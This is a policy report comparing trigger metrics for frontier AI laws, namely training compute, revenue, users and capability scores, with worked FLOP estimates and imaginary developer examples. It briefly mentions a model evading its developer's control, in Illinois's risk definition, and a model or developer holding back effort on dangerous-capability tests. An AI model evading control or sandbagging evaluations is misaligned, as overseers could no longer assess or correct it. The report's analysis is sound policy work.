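# Choosing the trigger metric for frontier AI obligations: compute, cost, revenue, users or capability scores

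## What a trigger metric is and how to judge one

A trigger metric is the quantity that determines whether a law's duties apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or the company that built it. The threshold is the value at which those duties begin. Lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have relied mostly on the amount of computation used to train a model, and several have added a test of the developer's revenue. Other candidates are the cost of training, a company's total spending on AI development, the number of users, and scores on capability tests. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union also has one.

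Legislatures used thresholds long before they regulated AI. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. A children's product is illegal if any part a child can reach contains more than 100 parts per million of lead. Both examples come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047. The report describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny.

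### Why the law measures a stand-in

The lead limit is easy to apply because a laboratory can measure the lead itself. Frontier AI laws target a risk that nobody can measure directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is a typical example. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

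Events of that size are too rare for anyone to estimate an accident rate, and a legislature that waited for one to happen would defeat the purpose of the law. Testing a model before release helps, but Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

If a law simply bound "anyone whose model poses a catastrophic risk", each developer would judge its own case, and most would presumably decide that the law didn't apply to them. An earlier AI rule in New York is a partial precedent. It let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found "widespread null compliance". A workable law needs a number that a company can look up and an official can check. Any such number will be a somewhat crude stand-in for risk, because the two are only loosely connected and because risk rises by degrees while a threshold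 is a single point.

### The basic terms

The US laws apply to foundation models. Illinois, California and New York all define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition covers a chatbot model that also writes software and reads medical scans, but not a chess program.

Training is the process in which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, each time it answers a question or takes an action. Both consume computing power, or "compute", and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which amounts to a single step of arithmetic. The US threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred million billion billion such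 steps. It is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. (Engineers use the nearly identical abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second, a speed, and commentary on these laws sometimes mixes up the two.)

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can give the new model much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the compute. Two models of similar ability may therefore fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold. Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes this point in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing at inference, which a count of training compute leaves out.

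Model-level triggers depend on a property of one model, such as its training compute or test scores, while developer-level triggers depend on a property of the company, such as its revenue. California's SB 53 uses one of each. Under the definitions published by the California Department of Technology, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Such definitions exclude companies that only use other people's models or build applications on them, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

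### The instruments in December 2026

The three state laws now have the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined large developers by what they spent on computing, but the 2026 amendments replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note from the law firm Cooley. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

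Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The law's disclosure and whistleblower rules begin on 1 January 2027, and its heavier framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan lead a bipartisan group behind the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

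| Instrument | Trigger metric and threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption of "systemic risk"; regulators can also designate models on other grounds | In force |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
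| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $50 million in revenue with at least $1 billion in AI development spending, and again above $5 billion with at least $10 billion, each over 36 months | Introduced July 2026; not law |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Performance on tests of cyber capability; threshold set in a classified process | Issued 2 June 2026; voluntary for developers |
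| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly active users in the EU | In force; covers online platforms and search engines |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the only US instrument in the table with a trigger based on what a model can do. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", but developers choose whether to take part, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The table includes the Digital Services Act, which is not an AI law, because it is a working example of a trigger based on user numbers.

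The EU AI Act applies its compute threshold flexibly. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a developer can rebut by showing that its model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. For models below the threshold, the regulator can weigh the data set, estimated training cost, energy use, test results and number of users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that these measures don't identify.

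### Four properties to choose from

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds by what they are a property of, and pair each with an example from outside AI.

Developer-level properties describe the company, such as its revenue or number of employees. US workplace safety rules, for example, partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs. Cost-level properties describe the resources that went into the model, such as training compute. The Clean Air Act has a comparable trigger, since a plant needs a permit if it could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry. Model-level properties, in the narrower sense used here, describe what the model does under test, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities. The lead limit is a trigger of this kind. Impact-level properties describe the model's footprint in the world after release,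 as the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users does for online platforms.

Their default advice is to choose the property that matches the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to shelter start-ups should use company size. One that fears misuse of a particular capability should test for that capability, and one that fears society's dependence on a few models should count users. Most AI law departs from this advice. The stated fear is weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which calls for capability tests, but the usual trigger is training compute. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger, and either proxy can be wrong.

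They do not think direct measures are ready either. They call risk evaluations and measures of impact "promising", but people do not yet agree on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know how many people use it. They advise against using training compute alone. They also caution against generic measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model while a huge company in another industry may only be trying AI out. The California definition partly addresses the problem of large companies in other industries, because it considers revenue only for a company that has already crossed the compute threshold. A supermarket chain with billions in sales and a modest chatbot would therefore not be covered.

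### Three questions for any metric

No single metric is best in every respect, so comparing them requires a fixed set of questions. Three are enough: whether the metric tracks risk, whether people can measure it, and whether a developer can game it.

A metric tracks risk if the developers above the threshold are dangerous and those below it are not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts this ideal. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would set thresholds to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. Every real threshold falls short in two ways: over-inclusion, which binds developers who pose little risk, and under-inclusion, which misses developers who pose much risk. The Center for Data Innovation commentary describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" of audits and paperwork on companies whose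 models could not cause a catastrophe.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned of under-inclusion: smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and a law confined to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". His veto message is quoted in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Other legislators have seen the same gap and accepted it for now. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

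California law already partly addresses measurability. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider outside comments, the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and three qualities of the definitions themselves. These qualities match, almost one for one, considerations that Bommasani and colleagues had set out a few months before SB 53 became law.

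One criterion for judging a trigger metric is whether someone can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, that the definition will apply. Developers estimate training compute in advance because they have to budget for it. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release. Timing limits which duties make sense, since a rule about handling training data is useless if the developer first learns a year after training ended that the rule applies.

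Another criterion is simplicity, which depends on how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. If they disagree, a law can stall while the parties argue about measurement.

The last criterion is whether anyone other than the developer can verify the metric's value. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a risk evaluation. They can check training compute only if someone monitors the data centers, and they may have no way to check the size of the training data.

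These criteria conflict. Training compute is known earliest but is hard for an outsider to confirm. Others can reproduce a test score, but it comes late. A drafter who wants to meet all three criteria will probably end up with more than one metric.

California's list omits gameability. Outside verification catches a developer that misreports its numbers, but not one that keeps its true numbers low, for instance by distilling a strong model into a cheap one. SB 53 does close some obvious gaps. It counts compute from later fine-tuning and other material modifications together with the original run, so a developer cannot stop just short of 10^26 FLOP and treat the remainder as a new project. It also adds up affiliated companies' revenue, which removes the incentive to put the AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

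One useful test of a metric is whether the easiest way to get under the threshold also makes the model safer. Toy makers get under a limit on lead by removing lead, which makes the toys safer for children. If the easiest way under an AI threshold leaves the model just as dangerous, developers near the threshold will eventually find it.

### Ten imaginary developers

A small example illustrates the two errors. Suppose there are ten developers and we know, as we couldn't in reality, that four of them (A, B, D and F) have models capable of contributing to a catastrophe. Developer C makes video models, which take a lot of compute but contain no knowledge of weapons. Developer F distilled its model from a stronger one. The table gives the training compute of each developer's largest model, in units of 10^25 FLOP, and its score out of 100 on an imaginary test of dangerous capabilities.

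| Developer | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Test score | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 85 | Yes |
| B | 40 | 90 | Yes |
| C | 25 | 20 | No |
| D | 15 | 75 | Yes |
| E | 12 | 35 | No |
| F | 8 | 65 | Yes |
| G | 6 | 68 | No |
| H | 4 | 15 | No |
| I | 2 | 30 | No |
| J | 1 | 10 | No |

If the trigger metric is compute and the threshold is 10, which is the real US figure of 10^26 FLOP, the law covers A, B, C, D and E, but misses F. C and E are harmless. Legislators could lower the threshold to 5 to cover F, but the law would then also cover G, which is harmless. If they instead raised it to 30 to exempt C and E, they would also exempt D.

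| Trigger | Developers covered | Harmless but covered | Dangerous but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 5 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 3 | 0 |
| Compute above 10 | A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 1 |
| Compute above 30 | A, B | 0 | 2 |
| Test score above 60 | A, B, D, F, G | 1 | 0 |
| Test score above 70 | A, B, D | 0 | 1 |

In the compute column, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. No threshold eliminates both, because harmless C sits above dangerous D and F. Choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP therefore means choosing which error to prefer, and the choice can greatly change how many models are covered. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26.

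Changing the metric can reduce both kinds of error. The test score ranks the developers better than compute does. With a threshold of 60, it covers one harmless developer and misses no dangerous ones, which beats the compute threshold of 10 on both counts. The ranking is still imperfect. G is harmless but scores above F, which is dangerous, perhaps because G's model knows the chemistry in the test but could never plan an attack. A threshold high enough to exclude G would therefore also miss F.

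The example makes test scores look better than they might be in practice because it takes the ten scores as given. A developer might hold back its best effort on the test, or regulators might not agree on what the test should include. A metric that tracks risk well on paper can therefore lose its advantage when judged on the other two questions.

### The duty decides how much error to accept

The right threshold also depends on what the developers above it have to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same ten developers could face either of two duties. A short public report costs each harmless developer $100,000 and prevents $2 million of expected harm at each dangerous one. An annual audit costs each harmless developer $5 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm at each dangerous one. Both harm figures are net of the dangerous developer's own costs. Thresholds can then be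 compared by adding two amounts, the number of harmless developers covered times the cost of the duty, and the number of dangerous developers missed times the harm the duty would have prevented at each.

For the report, a compute threshold of 5 gives the smallest total loss, $0.3 million, compared with $2.2 million at 10 and $4 million at 30, because requiring reports from three harmless companies costs very little. For the audit, the losses at those thresholds are $15 million, $16 million and $12 million, so the highest threshold is best even though it misses two dangerous developers. The best threshold differs for the same set of developers because a mistaken audit costs fifty times as much as a mistaken report, while an audit prevents only three times as much harm per dangerous developer.

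The same calculation shows when a better metric is worth its cost. Switching the audit's trigger from compute to a test score of 60 cuts the loss from $12 million to $5 million, which would justify spending up to $700,000 on testing each of the ten developers. For the report, the switch saves only $0.2 million, or $20,000 per developer, which is less than serious testing would cost. A rough, cheap metric can therefore be the right one for a light duty. It can also serve as a first screen for a heavy duty. Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute that way, if legislators use it at all.

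Actual laws broadly follow this pattern. In Illinois, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report need only list a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A developer can include this in a document it already publishes. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.

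The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of obligation in the federal bill. All frontier developers would have to publish reports on their models and notify the government of safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. Very large developers would, in addition, have to retain a licensed outside organization to assess their risk management continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time. According to CSIS, the EU imposes basic documentation and copyright duties from 10^23 FLOP and adds model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity at 10^25.

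In the example, a higher threshold on the same metric limited the audit to fewer developers by sparing the harmless ones. The US state laws and the federal bill instead narrow the group with a financial test. Limiting audits to developers who can afford them is a defensible aim. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the federal bill, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to AI investment would let "smaller innovators" build instead of navigating red tape. But a financial test doesn't measure danger. If developer F has a dangerous model and little money, it will be exempt from the audit.

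## Training compute: how it is counted and why laws chose it

All the enacted laws rely on training compute, which developers have to estimate because it isn't metered directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. One uses the size of the model and its training data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran.

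### Estimating from the model

A language model takes in its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For many such models the compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all.

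Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists. That is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of training data as on the size of the model. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A model more than six times larger took less, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because its developer used less than a tenth as many tokens.

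Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so P in the formula should count only these active parameters. Suppose a hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

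### Estimating from the hardware

The other method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the utilization, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the simplest case. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, it would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

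Developers reach the compute thresholds by using many chips at once. Suppose a company runs 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, according to the Commission's guidelines, and 40% is a plausible utilization. The run would then use 20,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4, or about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would pass the EU threshold after 15 days but would have to continue for 146 days to pass the US one.

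Utilization is the hardest of the four to estimate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. In this example, the total would be 4.6 × 10^25 at 30% utilization and 7.7 × 10^25 at 50%. Outsiders usually have to guess the figure, though a developer can measure its own.

### What the EU counts

The formulas do not specify which computing to include in the total. Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training, the longest stage for most models, uses a huge and varied data set. Fine-tuning then trains the model on narrower material, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. Developers may also use a model to generate synthetic training data.

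The AI Act's presumption applies when "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data they discard, unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. A developer that merges existing models, or starts from the weights of one, must also count the compute that went into those weights.

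The Commission excludes compute that only informs the developer's staff, such as compute used for evaluations and failed experiments. It also excludes the compute used to train a stronger "parent" model in distillation, which considerably affects how well the count tracks capability. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other data on the internet. Read literally, though, this exemption would let a developer lower its total by publishing the data it had generated.

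| Computing used for | EU guidelines | Text of California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Synthetic data kept private | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data available to the public | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
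| Training separate reward models | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 19 days on the 20,000 chips in the example. Very few companies that adapt models for their own customers would use nearly that much.

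The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission also requires that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The Commission chose the higher figure after estimating that eight models with about a billion parameters each took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

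### What California counts

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The EU counts only floating-point operations, which today's training mostly uses. If a developer switched to integer arithmetic, its training could in principle fall outside the EU's count but not California's.

SB 53's list of later work that counts toward the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack. The omission could matter near the threshold. A developer might spend 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^25 on private synthetic data, and 1.5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission's method counts all three and gives 1.05 × 10^26, but a literal reading of SB 53 gives 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the law's threshold of 10^26.

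California has no one-third rule for modifiers. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet its threshold, which appears to exclude a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model on a modest budget. The vetoed SB 1047 was more explicit about fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) explains that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

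Heim and Koessler propose that laws count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws, the research findings that link compute to performance, describe pre-training. In most cases they knew of, fine-tuning added only about 1% to the total, and the largest addition was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Measuring every fine-tuned version would also burden many small companies, a concern that still holds and that the EU's one-third rule partly addresses. The fine-tuning figures, however, are out of date because they were compiled before developers began building reasoning models with long reinforcement-learning runs. A law that ignored that stage today could miss a substantial part of the training compute.

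### Where the two numbers came from

The US figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what they found in red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it to expose its flaws.

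The order set a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this threshold made sense. Specialized biology tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a great many laboratories could cross it, and data quality affects those tools much more.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, leaving the rule's future in doubt. In California, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, had already used the order's threshold and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 kept both.

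The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds were both set relative to the largest models of the time, not derived from a measurement of danger. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's 10^25 threshold therefore covered the best models on the market, while the 10^26 threshold, about five times GPT-4's compute, was meant for the next generation. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP as of July 2024.

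The largest models have since passed both thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 22 times as much as GPT-4, released just under two years earlier, and is consistent with the growth of about five times a year reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026. Heim and Koessler had described a threshold ten to a hundred times below the largest models as "a very cautious approach" and the most likely to bind harmless developers. The EU's threshold is now in that range, although it has not changed.

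### The case for compute, tested

Heim and Koessler made the fullest argument for compute as a trigger. Pistillo and colleagues reached much the same view in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Lennart Heim co-wrote both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the two had been independent.

Heim and Koessler consider compute's most important merit to be that it rises with capability. As training compute grows, a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, falls in a regular way, and lower loss tends to bring better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people will come to depend on it. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". For example, Pistillo and colleagues note that small early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but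 scores jumped when training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

For this reason, they would use it only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and take some precautions. Which safeguards the developer has to keep should then depend on the test results. This limits the damage from false alarms, since the developer can drop the safeguards if the model proves harmless. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to test them.

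Developers generally know their compute in advance because they have to budget for the chips. The AI Act relies on this when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. A study for the Commission's research service by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. It also recommends that the EU clarify how certain they must be that they will exceed the threshold. The cumulative count can make this difficult, because a company may decide on extra reinforcement learning months after pre-training has finished and push a model planned at 9 × 10^24 FLOP above 10^25.

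Compute is also a single number, which makes it simpler to handle than data quality or a set of test scores. But the industry has no standard way of measuring it, as Heim and Koessler and Pistillo and colleagues all acknowledge. The Commission lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler reply that such details hardly matter when compute grows several times over each year. The arithmetic supports them, because at five times a year the frontier grows by 30% in about two months. The error matters mainly for a developer trying to finish just under the threshold.

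The obvious way for a developer to stay under a compute threshold is to use less compute, which, for a given design and training method, produces a weaker model and so lowers the risk. Heim and Koessler contrast this with a benchmark, where a developer might lower a model's score without reducing its ability. They accept that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a given ability requires, but regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction is fair as a matter of motive, but it makes little difference to the public why a dangerous model falls below the threshold.

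Pistillo and colleagues worry more about how companies account for compute. Companies might find "creative ways" to report it, split a project into pieces, outsource part of the project, or rent chips in a country with laxer rules. The counting rules block only the simplest of these tactics, splitting one model's training into stages.

The remaining argument for compute is fairness to small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP training run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, excluding staff and experiments. They call their assumed rental price rather optimistic, so the true costs were probably higher. A university department would not have reached the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so a fixed compute threshold covers developers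 with smaller and smaller budgets unless somebody raises it.

### Who checks the figure

Of the arguments for using training compute, outside verification depends most on arrangements that nobody has yet made. Pistillo and colleagues point out that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so officials could use billing records to check what a developer reports. Officials could do this without seeing the model or its data, which is an advantage over capability tests.

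In the 20,000-chip example, the bill would list 43.2 million chip-hours on H100s. At peak speed that is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, above the US threshold, but at 40% utilization it is 6.2 × 10^25, well below it. The bill therefore gives only an upper limit on the compute used, and the official still needs the developer's utilization figure to know whether the model exceeds the threshold. The bill also might not show which hours went into the final model and which went into failed experiments or serving customers.

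Many of the largest developers don't rent all their chips from an independent company. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors would therefore have few places to visit, but Google and Meta train large models of their own, so the company under inspection would own the records. Some researchers have proposed building the check into the chips, which would avoid this problem.

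Executive Order 14110 called for US cloud providers to identify foreign customers who were training large models, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring this in January 2024. That effort lost its basis when Trump revoked the order.

Regulators still depend mainly on what developers tell them. In the EU, the developer chooses the method, estimates the compute and documents its assumptions. The Commission can request information and evaluate models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's 2026 changes to its digital laws did not alter the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports. The Commission's powers give developers good reason not to lie, but they don't provide an independent compute estimate to compare with the developer's.

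Independent estimates can't fill that gap yet. When a developer publishes neither the size of its model nor its hardware, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. It uses models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so it wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. Because these estimates are derived from capability scores, they also can't be used to test whether compute tracks capability.

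### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025. Epoch compiled it by checking new releases from companies with enough chips to train one, the top of the main benchmark rankings, and the most downloaded large models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one entry.

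The evidence behind the entries varies a lot. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight entries have no figure. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are on the list because their abilities and OpenAI's resources suggest training on that scale. Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection, is the only model whose figure Epoch AI says it took directly from the developer's announcement. A further 22 models probably fall below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule them out.

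Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The Opus 4 figure is a guess of 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may not have crossed the US threshold. In May 2026, CSIS counted only about fifteen models between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, fewer than Epoch AI had listed a year earlier. Both counts rely on Epoch AI's estimates, and they presumably differ because each handled models without a solid figure differently. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months.

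Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is the main source for projections of future model counts. It first estimates the largest training run of each year from investment in chips, performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with a few close to it in compute and many far below. Finally, it draws the expected number of new models from that distribution and counts how many exceed a given threshold.

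| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median case, recent trends continue, which requires a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In the conservative case, investment stops growing once the clusters already under construction are finished, yet six times as many models exceed the threshold in 2030 as in 2027. These figures cover only "notable" models, such as those that are widely cited or set a record, and leave out fine-tuned versions, so a regulator that had to deal with every version would face more models.

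The projection was that about ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, but CSIS found only three in May of that year. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3. Growth in single training runs may have slowed, but secrecy is at least as likely an explanation, because the hardware has kept growing. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If one training run could use all of it at 40% utilization, it would pass 10^26 operations in about two days.

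## Where training compute stops tracking capability

Compute triggers are based on two assumptions: that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm. Researchers can test the first by comparing models' training compute with their benchmark scores. The second is harder to test because the catastrophes that frontier AI laws describe have not happened.

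### How well compute predicts test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among 122 models from ten major developers. Depending on the sample, 32% to 47% of the variation was specific to individual models and not explained by compute, developer or release date.

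Compute still has a large effect. With developer and date held constant, ten times as much compute would take a model from 50% on the exam to about 69%. But efficiency varies enough to cancel such differences. Among models from the major developers, again with developer and date held constant, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency got 41 times as much out of each operation as one at the 10th. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match another from the same company trained with 10^26, although the first would be below the EU threshold and the second at the US one.

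Compute matters more at the top of the rankings. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute in their earliest period, and 88% in their latest, when the best model was GPT-4.5. Between those two models, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while technical progress shared by all developers was worth only a 7.5-fold increase.

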